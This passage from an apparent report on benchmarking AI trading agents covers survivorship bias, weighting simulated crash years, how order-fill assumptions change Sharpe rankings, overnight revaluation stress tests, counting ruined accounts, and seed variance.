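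The choice of shares can also make past returns look too high. Wang's 56 companies are large today, so the sample excludes companies that failed. An equal investment in all 56 gained 40.1% in 2020, while the S&P 500 fund gained 17.2%.

Testing several regimes protects against judging an agent on one lucky period. Wang found that an instruction to keep half the account in cash improved the return by 24.3 percentage points in 2022 but reduced it by 24.8 points in 2020, so either year alone would have been misleading. Nguyen and Pham propose 500 simulated days divided between rising, falling and sideways markets. That would be a clear improvement on current practice, but 500 independent days without a crash would be consistent with a crash probability of 0.6% a day.

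The tester also has to weight each year's result by how often such years occur. Importance sampling in training needs the same correction for extra crashes. Suppose the tester chooses three years, one of which contains a crash that happens about once a decade. If a claim costs the seller in the previous example 40% of the account instead of 60%, the trade earns about 1% a year in the long run. But a simple average of the three test years would show a loss of about 8% a year, and the tester would reject the trade.

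Inserted crashes avoid the long wait and can be larger than any on record. The price paths are new, so no model can have memorised them. The difficulty is deciding what happens to orders during the crash. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran 12 trading strategies on identical simulated prices with different rules for filling orders. Each run had only 12 decisions. Agreement between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. When Xue replaced nearly ideal fills with delayed and partial ones, the agreement was:

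| Simulated market | Ranking by Sharpe ratio | Ranking by total return |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Highly volatile | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Sudden jumps | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The uncertainty is large, and the intervals for the calm and volatile markets overlap. Still, assumptions about fills seem to matter most in the conditions a crash test is meant to create, so testers should repeat the test with pessimistic fill assumptions. The simulated crash also has to affect the agent's other inputs. If prices fall by 30% while the news and option prices stay normal, an agent that reads the news faces a situation that a real crash would not produce.

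A simpler test is to revalue all open positions at the end of each day as if the market had fallen overnight by 10%, 20% or 30%, which doesn't require simulating the agent's behaviour. This also works on live accounts, and it would expose on the first day an agent that sells insurance against crashes. The last day's revaluation covers a crash that comes just after the test ends. The test doesn't measure how the agent would trade during a slower fall.

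A test that keeps ruined accounts closed matches the situation of an owner who has no more money to put in, as permanent ruin does in training. The ruined accounts must stay in the averages, or the results will describe only the survivors. LiveMACE defines tail loss as the average of the worst 5% of hourly returns, which is 36 hours in a 30-day test. An account that lost everything in one hour and had no other losses would show a tail loss of only 2.8%. Its total return would be −100%, so testers should report total return and the share of ruined accounts separately from tail loss. If none of 100 independent accounts fails, the upper bound on the ruin rate is about 3%, but the accounts are independent only if each trades in a separate simulated market.

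A sensible test combines these methods. The tester simulates crashes to measure how much the agent could lose, then calculates the long-run result for several plausible crash rates instead of relying on the rate in the record. Each agent also needs several runs. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

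Short live trials are still worth running because they can expose practical failures that a simulation misses. During one 48-hour period on DXAP, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective exit order because the system had reached a limit on the number of such orders it could place.
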